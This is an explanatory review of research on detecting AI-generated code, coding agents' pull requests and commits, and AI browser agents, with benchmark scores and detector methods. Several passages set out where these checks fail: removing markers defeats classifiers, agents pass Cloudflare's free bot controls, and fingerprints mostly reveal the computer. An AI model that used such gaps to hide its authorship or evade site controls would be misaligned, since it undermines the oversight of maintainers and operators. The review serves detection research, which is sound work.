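Five teams did better than Ispas and Nisioi. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, placed tenth with a score of 0.698, using a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Yotkova and colleagues scored 0.656 with a two-level decision tree and raised that to 0.674 by adding a few hand-written rules. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, scored 0.305.

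Ispas and Nisioi got their 0.737 from CodeBERT too, but they trained it on equal amounts of each language and held out one language at a time to test it on an unfamiliar one. They sometimes stripped comments or masked text and numbers so that the model could not depend on them, and they chose the cut-off using a set of difficult examples. They did not measure how much each step contributed, but Skurla and colleagues' results suggest that the cut-off matters a great deal. Their model scored 0.48 with the usual cut-off of 0.5, and 0.70 when they accepted "machine" only at a reported probability of 1.0. The model had been far too confident on unfamiliar code, but its scores still partly separated people from machines.

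Another CodeBERT entry, which lacked such precautions, did badly on unfamiliar code. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (G, M and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.9935 on training data and 0.3532 on new languages and domains. On the new material, the detector caught 88 per cent of the machine-written code, but its precision was 0.221, so nearly four in five of the samples it flagged were not machine-written. If the share of machine code in this test is close to AICD Bench's 22 per cent, flagging samples at random would have been about as precise.

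A maintainer can check a detector for false alarms by running it on code the project accepted before 2021, when the first AI coding tools appeared. People almost certainly wrote that code, so any flag on it can be treated as a false alarm. If the detector flags a tenth of it, the cut-off is too low for that project. The check doesn't measure how much AI code the detector misses, and people's coding habits may have changed since then, but it takes little effort and needs no AI samples.

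### Why narrower studies report higher scores

The same detector can score above 0.98 in validation and below 0.4 on new code. The high accuracies in narrower studies may still be correct, but they come from an easier test. When a study draws its training and test samples from the same sites, languages and models, it measures whether a detector can recognise code similar to its training data. Chauhan and Nur mention GPTSniffer, an early detector that did well on code from ChatGPT but generalised poorly to other models.

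Changing only the model is a fairly easy test. CodeMirage, an earlier benchmark, has 210,000 samples from ten models, and Orel and colleagues cite F1 scores above 0.80 on it for fine-tuned detectors tested on unseen models and paraphrased code. Scores collapsed in AICD Bench when the kind of program changed as well. Investigators can rarely choose what kind of program to examine, so AICD Bench's harder settings are usually more relevant.

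Narrow datasets also contain accidental clues. In the competition's training data, Yotkova and colleagues noticed about 5,000 samples that began with a line containing only the name of a programming language, such as "python". Chatbots often put this name at the top of a block of code, and whoever collected the samples had evidently copied it too. A rule that flagged these lines scored 0.05 higher in macro F1 than answering "human" every time. The rule works for pasted chatbot output, but an agent that edits files directly is unlikely to leave such a line.

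Length is also an unreliable sign of AI authorship. Ispas and Nisioi found that the AI samples in the training data averaged 1,053 characters and the human samples 600. But 91.5 per cent of the training code was Python, and in C++ and Java the human samples were longer. A detector that has learned from Python to treat long code as AI-written will therefore mislabel human-written Java.

Even comments are a less reliable sign of AI authorship than they seem. Yotkova and colleagues found them to be the best evidence of machine-written code, but Chauhan and Nur give two examples of the opposite pattern. Their detector classified a human's terse one-line function as AI-written and a heavily commented GPT-4 function as human-written. Anyone who judges code by eye using a list of supposed AI habits faces the same problem and has no measured error rate.

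### Naming the model family

The second task in AICD Bench is to decide which of 11 model families wrote a code sample, or whether a person did. The best detector, an encoder called ModernBERT, got a macro F1 of 0.328, compared with 0.057 for guessing. Averaged over all detectors, the score was 0.149 for models that had appeared in training and 0.046 for new models from the same families. A family's style apparently doesn't carry over well from one model to the next, which is a problem for a method that has to work on new releases.

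ModernBERT recognised 99.6 per cent of the human samples and 80.7 per cent of OpenAI's, but only 17.9 per cent of Gemini's and 7 per cent of DeepSeek's. It attributed more than half of Gemini's samples to Gemma, another Google family. ModernBERT also misclassified as human 47.6 per cent of the samples from StarCoder, a family trained largely on open-source human code. OpenAI's result was probably high partly because its family has only two members, the closely related GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

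SemEval's Subtask B gave similar results. Ispas and Nisioi came seventh of 34 with a score of 0.422, and Skurla and colleagues came 13th with 0.396. In Ispas and Nisioi's tests, human and OpenAI code were again easy to identify and DeepSeek's was the hardest. The similarity is only weak confirmation, because the competition and the benchmark draw on the same earlier collection.

Chauhan and Nur's first detector for this subtask was 88.4 per cent accurate with a macro F1 of 0.086, nearly the same scores as labelling every sample "human" would give. When they gave the rare families more weight in training, macro F1 rose to 0.345 in validation and accuracy fell to 78.7 per cent.

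Matching code to a model family gives an investigator at best a hint about where to look, if the code is the only evidence. A match to OpenAI is some evidence if the true source is among the candidates, but a match to most other families is very weak evidence.

### Code by a person and a model together

AICD Bench's third task adds hybrid code, and code from models prompted or trained to imitate people, to the human and AI classes. ModernBERT did best again, with a macro F1 of 0.617. The results for each true class, in per cent, were:

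| True class | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Labelled hybrid | Labelled imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.7 | 7.4 | 14.6 | 1.3 |
| AI | 2.8 | 78.1 | 13.2 | 5.9 |
| Hybrid | 2.2 | 58.1 | 39.1 | 0.6 |
| Imitation | 7.3 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 72.2 |

Most hybrid samples were classified as AI-written. This is less of a failure than it seems, because the researchers define a hybrid as human code that a model has rewritten or completed. About 100,000 of the hybrids are programs that Llama 3.3 rewrote from start to finish. Hardly any of the person's wording may remain in them, even if the idea and structure do, so a detector that relies on wording has little basis for classifying them as anything but AI.

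The definition also leaves out the reverse case, in which an agent writes the code and a person edits it, as in the memory-leak example. This is probably common in pull requests, but the benchmark gives no error rate for it. The labels don't show whether the person or the model wrote each line, so even a correct verdict of "hybrid" would not show how much of the work the model did.

As in the first task, unfamiliar sources were the main problem. The neural detectors scored above 0.71 on samples from the same sources as their training data and below 0.25 on others. In SemEval's Subtask C, Skurla and colleagues came fifth of 32 with a score of 0.686. When they examined their system on related data, the hybrid class had the lowest F1, and the most common confusion was again between machine-written and hybrid code.

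### Old models and real repositories

All these datasets lag behind the tools people use. Droid, the 2025 collection, covers 43 models and seven languages. AICD Bench added newer models, including some that reason at length before answering, but its latest, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, date from the first half of 2025. Its two OpenAI models date from 2024, and some of its StarCoder and Llama models from 2023. SemEval's Subtask B covers ten model families, but not Gemini. Neither AICD Bench nor Subtask B includes any Anthropic models, so a family classifier trained on them cannot identify code as Claude's, even though Claude is the model behind one of the most common agents in public repositories.

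The benchmarks also contain snippets that models wrote on request, whereas an agent reads a project, copies its conventions, runs the tests and revises its work. An agent's code should therefore look more like the code around it, which would make it harder to identify, but the benchmarks can't measure how much harder. Researchers have started to collect agents' real work. *Agent or Human?* (2026) comes with data on 7.8 million commits, each described by 39 features. Such records also include the commit's text, which identified agents much better than the added code did in Ghaleb's tests.

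*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran several AI-code detectors on repositories from 2021 to 2025. In active repositories, the amount of code flagged as likely AI-written fell over time, while the figure for comments stayed level. AI coding tools went from a novelty to a routine part of the job in those years, so it is much more likely that the detectors were missing code from newer models, or had been flagging human code all along, than that programmers were giving the tools up.

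## Testing commit messages and pull requests

Anyone who submits a change has to describe it in commit messages and in the title and text of the pull request. Agents differ from one another much more in these descriptions than in their code. For most of the agents studied so far, a classifier can identify the agent even after someone has deleted the markers that identify it. Telling agents from people is harder, because much of the difference is that agents write longer messages. Another method tests whether a new commit fits the earlier work of the account that submitted it, without trying to detect an agent.

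### How AIDev got its labels

Two studies by Ghaleb produced the best-known results, and both used AIDev, the dataset of agents' pull requests. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, describe how they built it, with a different GitHub search for each agent:

| Agent | What the search looked for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | A branch name starting with "codex/" |
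| GitHub Copilot | A branch name starting with "copilot/", and Copilot's account |
| Cursor | A branch name starting with "cursor/" |
| Devin | Devin's bot account |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" |

Every search in the table relies on a declared marker, so AIDev contains only agent work that carries one. If a developer runs Cursor under their own account and names the branch (a line of work within a project) "fix-leak", the search misses the pull request. That pull request could also be among the 6,618 that AIDev labels as human. Li and colleagues sampled these from projects with more than 500 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity) and excluded only work they had already attributed to an agent.

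Researchers have since found many errors in the human label. Ghaleb found explicit signs of an agent's help, such as "Generated with" lines or links to an agent's session, in 334 pull requests labelled as human, or 5 per cent. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) searched for bot accounts as well as the names of AI tools, checked the matches by hand, and removed 1,044 pull requests, or 16 per cent. Their figure includes ordinary automation, so it isn't an estimate of undisclosed agent use. Both counts miss agent work that left no sign.

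Without a marker of AI use, it can be impossible to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a pull request. *Agent or Human?* describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The public evidence doesn't show who was right, but a dataset that treats unmarked work as human would label this pull request human-written.

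*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the later version of the dataset, which holds 932,791 agent pull requests. Only 33,596 of them, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, include the commits and code needed for a full analysis. The collection stops on 1 August 2025. Claude Code had appeared that February and Codex in May, so the data on these two agents covers only their first few months on GitHub.

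### A 97 per cent score with no human work in the test

Ghaleb's first study, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, appeared in January 2026 and used 33,580 of these pull requests. Ghaleb computed 53 features of each, such as the number of commits, the length of the description, the density of comments and the hour of submission, then dropped 12 that largely duplicated others. The best classifier was XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Ghaleb trained it on four-fifths of the pull requests and tested how well it identified the agent behind each of the rest, repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing. This gave the F1 of 97.2 per cent.

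That figure is a weighted average, so it mostly reflects Codex. F1 ranged from 0.99 for Codex and Copilot to 0.67 for Claude Code. The unweighted average across agents (macro F1) works out to about 0.89. The classifier missed 43 per cent of Claude Code's 458 pull requests, attributing 137 to Devin.

A more serious problem is that the data contained no human class, so the classifier would have attributed any person's pull request to an agent. Ghaleb nevertheless wrote that the models could "accurately detect undisclosed agent-generated PRs" and suggested that maintainers use them to flag likely AI contributions. The experiment supports neither the claim nor the suggestion, because Ghaleb didn't measure how often the classifier would mistake a person's work for an agent's. Ghaleb left it to future research to test the models on agent-written work that people had submitted themselves.

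Ghaleb also misread the study's most important feature, the share of a pull request's commits with multiline messages, concluding that Codex stood out for "extensive multiline commit messages". XGBoost's importance scores show only how much a feature helps, not whether an agent scores high or low on it. Ghaleb later checked the direction and found that Codex was recognisable by its short commit messages, which had a median length of 35 characters.

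Many of the extra lines in other agents' messages were markers. A one-line message with a co-author trailer under it counts as multi-line, so the first study had treated the trailer as writing style. In the original text, the multi-line share was 55 per cent for Copilot and 84 per cent for Devin. After Ghaleb removed the markers, the shares fell to 2 and 28 per cent, and Claude Code became the agent with the most multi-line messages. The same error will affect any study that computes its features before deleting markers from the text.

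### How AgenTag works

In August 2026 Ghaleb published AgenTag, which addresses most of these problems. It uses four kinds of evidence: the title and description of the pull request, the commit messages, the lines of code added, and 41 behavioural features similar to those in the first study.

Before measuring anything, AgenTag removes declared markers in three rounds. It deletes trailers such as "Co-authored-by", then links and templates used only to identify a tool, and finally agents' names in ordinary sentences. The last round also deletes some words that don't refer to an agent, such as "cursor" in a pull request about databases, so it may remove a little real evidence.

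Neural encoders then turn the texts and the code into lists of numbers, and a small network compresses the combined list into 128 numbers, which are the pull request's coordinates. Training adjusts the network to place pull requests by the same agent close together and those by different agents far apart. Each agent's centre is the average position of its training examples.

To identify a new pull request, AgenTag computes its position and looks for the centre with the highest cosine similarity:

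similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if the two positions lie in the same direction from the origin, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. If the space had only two dimensions, Codex's centre might be at (1, 0) and Claude Code's at (0.6, 0.8). A pull request at (0.8, 0.6) would then have a similarity of 0.80 to Codex and 0.96 to Claude Code, so AgenTag would name Claude Code.

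AgenTag can also answer "an unknown agent" when a pull request lies far from every centre. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would do so for one at (−0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of −0.60 to Codex and 0.28 to Claude Code. Given ten pull requests by a new agent, AgenTag can average their positions to create another centre, without retraining the network.

### Naming the agent

Ghaleb tested each stream separately on two tasks, naming one of the five agents and deciding between agent and person. These are the F1 scores on samples that Ghaleb balanced between the classes:

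| Evidence | Which agent | Agent or person |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Commit messages | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Both texts | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Added code | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| All four streams | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Nearly all the signal is in the text. The behavioural features alone scored 0.85 at identifying the agent, but many of them, such as the length of the description, also measure text. Adding the code to all the other features made no difference. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code, and none scored above 0.59.

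For human programmers, the code itself was the main evidence. Ghaleb suggests that agents differ less in their code because their training favours conventional code. That is plausible, but AgenTag used only the first 4,000 characters of added code, and its encoders had no training for this task, so a better model of code might find more differences. *Agent or Human?*, using later data and different methods, also found code to be much weaker evidence than messages, so the result probably doesn't depend on Ghaleb's choice of encoder.

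On the natural mix of pull requests, AgenTag reached a weighted F1 of 0.96 and a macro F1 of 0.84. XGBoost did about as well with the behavioural features alone (0.95 and 0.85), so AgenTag's learned space adds little when the agent is already known. Its advantage is that it can reject unknown agents and add new ones, though it does both less well than it identifies known agents.

To test rejection, Ghaleb trained the network on four agents, treated the fifth as unknown, and repeated this for each agent. The AUC averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.80 for Claude Code to 0.91 for Devin. The test included only agents, so it doesn't show whether AgenTag would label a person's pull request "none of these". An investigator would first have to run the separate test that distinguishes agents from people, and Ghaleb did not measure the errors from running the two tests in sequence.

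After Ghaleb added the missing agent using ten examples, macro F1 over all five agents was 0.67, and F1 for the new agent averaged 0.55. A simpler version without the trained network scored higher on the new agent (0.61) but lower over all five (0.60), partly because it attributed other agents' work to the new one. Comparing the two versions only on the new agent would therefore favour the one that was worse overall.

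Scores also fall on unfamiliar projects and later pull requests. Using only the two texts, macro F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.74 on repositories absent from training. It fell to 0.75 when Ghaleb trained on the earliest 70 per cent of the pull requests and tested on the rest, and Claude Code's F1 in that test was 0.43. All of the data came from a period of about seven months. An investigator who used the same training data in late 2026 would be applying it to agents more than a year newer than those in the data.

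### What is left without the markers

AIDev's label for Claude Code comes from a line of text, so a classifier that reads the line is partly rediscovering the label. Ghaleb measured this effect by running the text classifier with and without the markers:

| Agent | F1 with markers | F1 without markers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 0.945 | 0.878 |
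| Cursor | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 0.717 | 0.446 |

Removing the markers makes almost no difference for Codex and Copilot, but Claude Code's score falls from 0.72 to 0.45. Most of that drop comes from the trailers alone. (The 0.56 given earlier for Claude Code also excludes markers, but it includes the behavioural features.)

Even 0.72 is poor for text that includes the markers, because a plain text search for the co-author line would reach an F1 of about 0.93 on the same data. All 458 of Claude Code's pull requests contain the line, and only 0.2 per cent of the other agents' do. The search can't miss any of Claude Code's, because they were labelled by that line. A maintainer should still search for markers before trying a classifier. If the search finds nothing, the classifier may well recognise Codex or Copilot, but its result is weak evidence for or against Claude Code.

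Some of the remaining differences are easy to see without software. Copilot opened 97 per cent of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Devin often started its messages with a conventional label, such as "feat:" for a new feature. Claude Code usually wrote a summary line and then a bulleted list. Its median commit message was 231 characters long after Ghaleb removed the trailer, while the next-highest median for any agent was 58.

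Ghaleb counts Copilot's "Initial plan" lines as a habit because Copilot doesn't write them to identify itself, but *Agent or Human?* treats them as a leftover signature. The choice affects how well a detector scores. In that paper's comparison of Copilot's commits with human commits of similar size, a word-based detector had an AUC of 0.91 with the "Initial plan" lines and co-author trailers left in, and 0.74 without them.

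It seems better to treat "Initial plan" as a marker, because it is a fixed product of Copilot's workflow and whether it reaches the project's history depends on how the maintainer merges the pull request. In the commits that *Agent or Human?* examined, the share of Copilot messages with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3 per cent in February 2026 to 8.8 per cent in April, and later recovered. Ghaleb's figure of 0.97 for Copilot without markers therefore probably overstates how recognisable Copilot's writing is.

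### Telling agents from people

AIDev has no commits for its 6,618 human pull requests, so Ghaleb downloaded them from GitHub for 6,403 of these and then trained AgenTag on equal numbers of agent and human cases. With all four streams, it reached an F1 of 0.89. But the human cases came from more popular projects, so the classifier could have been detecting the kind of project rather than the author. Ghaleb checked this with the 810 repositories that contained both agent and human cases, testing on repositories absent from training. With the title and description alone, F1 fell only from 0.85 to 0.81, so most of the difference comes from who wrote the text.

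The human class still included declared AI cases and bots like those Duma and colleagues had removed for their own study a few months earlier. The mislabelled AI cases would tend to lower the measured score. Ordinary bots could raise it, because many of them fill in rigid templates, and a classifier that learned to label those templates "human" would score well without getting better at recognising people. The net effect is unknown, and repeating the test on the cleaned set would be a simple way to measure it.

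The mislabelled cases also provided a check on AgenTag, which never saw the markers. Markers appeared in 5 per cent of all the "human" pull requests, but in 39 per cent of the 87 to which AgenTag gave a probability above 0.9 of being an agent's. The classifier must therefore be detecting real signs of agent work. The other 61 per cent of the 87 could be undisclosed agent work or false alarms, and the data can't separate the two.

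Tests with equal numbers of agent and human cases are also unrealistic. *Agent or Human?* used about 2.7 million commits from June 2025 to August 2026, of which 5.9 per cent carried an agent's marker. It hid the markers and tested several detectors on repositories absent from training. The best detector, which used the words of the message and the code, had an AUC of 0.86. At a cut-off chosen on other data, it caught half of the agent commits, but two-thirds of the commits it flagged had a human label (a precision of 0.33). Some of those may be agent work without a marker, in which case the true precision is higher.

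Most of the gap between this result and AgenTag's comes from the different proportions of agent and human cases in the samples. On a sample with equal numbers of each, a detector using only commit messages reached an F1 of 0.78, about the same as AgenTag's 0.77 with the same kind of evidence. That detector's precision falls to 0.17 when recalculated for the real share of agent cases, 5.9 per cent. AgenTag's 0.89 is also not the probability that an accused contributor used an agent.

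The detectors relied mainly on length. In a typical project, the median commit message had 73 words if Claude Code wrote it and 10 if a person did. A detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed had an AUC of 0.789, while one with 32 features had 0.792. The researchers also compared agent and human commits of similar size from the same project, month and programming language. For Claude Code, the AUC fell to 0.54 with the 32 features and 0.60 with the word-based detector, which is close to guessing. For Copilot, the values were 0.69 and 0.74. People who write long, careful commit messages are therefore the most likely to be falsely accused.

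People's commit messages have also become longer since 2020, perhaps partly because some people now use AI to write them, so old human work is a poor comparison. Using human commits from 2023 and 2024 made detection look easier, raising the AUC from 0.79 to 0.84. A maintainer can still use code from before 2021 to check for false alarms, but a low false-alarm rate on old commit messages may not hold for new ones.

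Agents absent from the training data were even harder to detect. When trained without Claude Code commits, the word-based detector had an AUC of 0.52 on them, and the feature-based detector had 0.70. At a cut-off chosen on the other agents, the feature-based detector caught only 0.5 per cent of Claude Code's commits. Performance also changed over time. The same detector, trained on data from June 2025, had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The AUC was lowest in the months when fewer Copilot messages contained its usual templates.

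A recent general-purpose model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, did no better than the specialised detectors. Given 16 labelled examples and no further training, it had an AUC of 0.80 on a sample of 4,000 commits, compared with 0.85 for the best specialised detector.

*Agent or Human?* recommends that maintainers who need to know which commits an agent wrote should require disclosure, for instance by automatically checking commits for a trailer. Some projects already ask for more than a trailer. Picoclaw, whose policy is quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), makes contributors state whether a change is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. The infrastructure tool Terraform asks agents to identify themselves in the pull request title. It is unclear how many contributors comply.

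### Comparing a commit with the account's history

A different test compares a new commit with the earlier work of the account that submitted it, and needs no examples of agents' work. Ravich and Fire designed such a test to catch intruders who use a maintainer's stolen credentials, but the same comparison might reveal that a contributor has started to use an agent.

They collected 398,505 commits to the Linux kernel by 4,474 developers, dated from April 2005 to June 2026. They trained the detector's model on 278,027 of these, by 3,131 developers, and kept the other developers' commits for calibration and testing. Before training, they merged each developer's different names and addresses, removed email addresses, links and sign-off lines from the messages, and replaced numbers in the code with placeholders. The model, UniXcoder, processes both code and prose. Like AgenTag, it learned to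 place work from the same source close together, but here each source was a person. Developers tend to stay in one part of the kernel, so the model could learn to recognize the part instead of the developer. To prevent this, the training method can draw each batch of examples from a single part.

The AUC of 0.93 was measured on 13,440 pairs of commits by 672 developers who were not in the model's training data. Half the pairs had the same author. Messages alone gave an AUC of 0.931, code alone 0.907, and both together 0.932. The code thus helped to identify people, although it had added nothing to AgenTag's identification of agents. Ravich and Fire acknowledge that their control for topic is coarse, so some of the signal may come from the subject of the work.

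To check a new commit, the detector measures its similarity to each of the account's previous 20 commits. It subtracts each similarity from 1 to get a distance, then averages the distances. If the similarities average 0.4, the average distance is 0.6. For accounts with long histories, the detector then ranks this average against those of the account's earlier commits. An average of 0.6 would be unusual for an account whose commits are usually around 0.2, but not for one whose commits often reach 0.7.

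For changes under 1,000 characters, the detector uses only the message, because so little code shows hardly any style. For changes over 6,000 characters, it uses only the code. Between those sizes, it uses both and weights them equally.

### The PHP and ForceMemo attacks

Ravich and Fire tried the detector on two real attacks without retraining it. On 28 March 2021, someone added two commits to PHP, a programming language used by many websites, under the names of the maintainers Rasmus Lerdorf and Nikita Popov. The commits looked like typo fixes but contained a backdoor that would have let an attacker run code on other people's servers. The maintainers caught the backdoor before any release. Popov (2021) explained that the project's server had accepted changes from anyone with a valid password, which Popov had not known. The PHP team suspected that its user database had leaked.

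The detector ranked 26,680 commits by 29 members of the PHP organisation from most to least unusual. A reviewer working down the list would have seen 248 innocent commits before the first forgery and a total of 274 before the second, about 1 per cent of the list. Both forgeries were short, so their ranking depended on their messages. A version that used only the code would have ranked 11,700 innocent commits ahead of the first forgery. Two forgeries are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

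In the 2026 ForceMemo campaign, attackers used stolen credentials to rewrite existing commits in hundreds of Python projects on GitHub. They kept the victim's name and the original date but replaced the code with a backdoor and usually changed the message to something like "Update README.md". Ravich and Fire studied 62 of these forgeries in 40 projects. They could score only 28, because the other 34 carried the names of people with fewer than five earlier commits available. To score even those 28, they had to reduce the number of earlier commits used for comparison from 20 to five.

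In the median case, a reviewer would have had to read one innocent commit before reaching the forgery. In the worst case it was 126, or 42 per cent of that project's list. The four worst results involved accounts whose owners had made large, irregular changes, such as bulk uploads of data, so another large change did not look unusual.

All 28 forgeries were large enough for the detector to use only the code. The attackers' code contained long blocks of encoded data, which would look out of place in most people's work, so the detector may have been reacting more to the backdoor than to a change of author. That would still help a project defend itself, but it makes ForceMemo weaker evidence that the method can recognise who wrote a commit. A scan for encoded blocks might have found the same forgeries, including those on accounts with too little history to score.

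### What a mismatch can mean

A commit that doesn't fit an account's history may come from a thief, as in the PHP attack, or from the account's owner using a new tool. If a developer who usually writes ten-word messages starts using Claude Code and doesn't edit its messages, they will suddenly become several times longer. The detector would probably flag these commits, at least on small changes, where it depends on the message. But Ravich and Fire didn't test this or measure how often an agent triggers a false alarm about a stolen account.

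A mismatch with an account's earlier work shows only that the new work is unusual for that account. Often there is an ordinary reason, such as a developer moving to another part of the project, adopting a new employer's rules for commit messages, importing a large batch of files or submitting a patch that a colleague wrote. Bogomolov and colleagues also found that developers' style changes over time.

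Later commits can help separate the explanations. A lasting change to long, structured messages fits a new agent better than a stolen account, especially if an agent's configuration file appears in the project at about the same time. One strange commit from an unfamiliar login, followed by a return to the old style, is more worrying. The platform's login records would be better evidence of theft than anything in the commit, but the quickest check is usually to ask the owner through a channel other than the account.

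A commit that fits an account's history doesn't prove that a human wrote it. If an agent wrote the account's last 20 commits, the detector compares new commits with the agent's style, so someone who steals the account and uses the same agent could match the history better than the owner writing by hand. Ravich and Fire did not look for AI-assisted commits in their data or remove them, so an agent may have written part of some histories they treated as one person's style.

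## Testing browsing sessions

A browsing session contains little writing, so website operators who suspect an agent have to judge by how the visitor's browser connects and how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. In controlled studies from 2026, typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished agents from people with almost no errors. But these studies tested known agents on prepared tasks, with at most 56 people doing the same tasks, and none measured how often ordinary visitors to a live website would be mistaken for agents.

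### What a website can record

A website can collect evidence about a visitor before the page loads. It sees the visitor's IP address, and the browser opens an encrypted connection by sending a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. Different programs send different lists, so a site can reduce the list to a short code and compare it with the codes of known browsers. Each request also carries headers, lines of text that give the browser's name and version, the user's preferred languages and the purpose of the request. A site can check whether the headers are consistent with one another and with the encryption list.

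Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read the browser's fingerprint, which is made up of properties such as screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores. The script can also record behaviour, usually to the millisecond. For example, if a visitor presses A at 0 milliseconds and releases it at 95, then presses I at 210 and releases it at 300, the hold times are 95 and 90 milliseconds and the gap between the keys is 115. A classifier uses the averages and spreads of these times, along with similar measures of scrolling and mouse movement.

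### Why older checks miss agents

Many older bots request pages without using a browser. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested three traditional crawlers, programs that copy websites by following links. The crawlers ran none of the scripts on the page, and their encryption lists alone identified all three without error.

An agent that controls a real copy of Chrome sends Chrome's list of encryption methods and runs the page's scripts. If it runs on the user's computer, it also has an ordinary home IP address. It can handle a page it has never seen and may be able to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to stop bots.

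Some agents don't use a browser. Cequence (2026), a security company, describes agents that send requests directly, often from home IP addresses and with valid login details. These agents run no page scripts, so tests that use scripts to record browser properties and behaviour collect no data on them. Cequence's statement that "AI agents do not run browsers" is wrong as a general claim, since every agent in the studies below ran one. A visitor's failure to run scripts suggests automation, but doesn't distinguish an AI agent from an older kind of crawler.

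Agents can also identify themselves, for instance by signing their requests cryptographically, but few do. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports figures from Arkose Labs, which sells fraud prevention. Between July and September 2026, 97.7 per cent of the legitimate agent sessions the company observed had no verified identity. A missing signature is therefore almost no evidence that a visitor is human.

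### FP-Agent

To compare agents with people, Wang built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying to a forum thread. Seven agents each made 1,000 visits, divided among the tasks. Five were commercial products (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Manus) and two were open-source (Browser Use and Skyvern). Wang also recruited 56 undergraduates to do each task three times on their own computers. That should have produced 504 sessions, but Wang reports 546. Every visitor had a separate copy of the site at its own address, so the labels are much more reliable than those in the pull-request datasets.

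Wang trained XGBoost, the method Ghaleb used on pull requests, on four-fifths of the sessions. The model then sorted the rest into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. The F1 score was 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, 0.9994 with behaviour alone, and 1 with both.

Browser fingerprints did worse because they mostly describe the computer. On the same Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical fingerprints, so the classifier labeled them all Atlas. An agent running in someone's own browser may likewise share that person's fingerprint. No agent in the study shared a fingerprint with a student, but Wang warns that this may not hold elsewhere, because the students used their own machines.

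The agents' ways of entering text were much more distinctive:

| Agent | How it filled in a text field |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted the text with the Ctrl+V shortcut |
| Atlas, Comet | Triggered a paste without the usual shortcut |
| Claude for Chrome | Set the field's content directly; typed only when told to, with less than 1 millisecond between keys |
| Skyvern | Inserted long text directly, except for the last 20 characters, which it typed |
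| Browser Use | Typed about 65 characters a second |
| Manus | Typed about 18 characters a second |

A fast human typist manages about eight keystrokes per second. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly than any agent, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Their mouse pointers left continuous trails, while an agent's pointer appeared at the target when it clicked. The agents also scrolled in jumps, some of which took no measurable time.

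Contradictions between the layers can also reveal an agent. ChatGPT Agent's browser sometimes identified its computer as a Mac, but the agent pasted with Ctrl+V, where a Mac user would press Command+V. A site can check for such mismatches without training a detector on that agent.

The near-perfect scores depend on familiar tasks. When Wang trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flight booking. Adding browser fingerprints raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents used the same machines in training and testing, so the classifier could recognise the computers. The behaviour-only scores are a safer guide to performance on an unfamiliar site. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers these scores, so the classifier may have separated agents from people better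 than the scores indicate.

Wang also tested the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. With both AI-bot settings switched on, Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. FP-Agent detected all seven. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it was trained on hundreds of sessions by the same agents on the same website. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself. The test doesn't cover Cloudflare's paid products, but it shows that visitors who get past the free controls may not be people.

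A site that wants to act during a visit must also observe enough behaviour first. FP-Agent's scores levelled off after about one minute when it used both kinds of fingerprint, and after about three minutes when it used only behaviour.

### Adding the connection to the test

Kang and colleagues combined behaviour with evidence from the connection. They ran six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern) through seven test pages 30 times each. On one page, for example, a button appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Thirty people did the same tasks, and each of the three crawlers made 30 visits. In each round of testing, they trained the classifier on 29 sessions from each class and tested it on the remaining one, so the person being tested was never in the training data.

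The published averages for the connection include the crawlers, which are easy to identify. In this table, the last column averages the scores for the six agents and people only:

| Evidence | F1 with crawlers | F1 without crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Encryption and connection settings | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Headers | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | not tested | 1.00 |
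| Everything combined | not tested | 1.00 |

Kang and colleagues left crawlers out of the combined test, but they conclude that it classified agents, crawlers and people with 100 per cent accuracy.

Evidence from the connection again reflects the computer more than the agent. Four agents put one encryption method first and two put another, but Kang and colleagues point out that Chrome's order depends on whether the processor has hardware support for a particular method. Using the encryption settings, the classifier recognised people with an F1 of 0.97, but it may only have learned to recognise one researcher's laptop, which all 30 participants had used. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical connections, and Gemini's F1 was zero with either the encryption settings or the headers.

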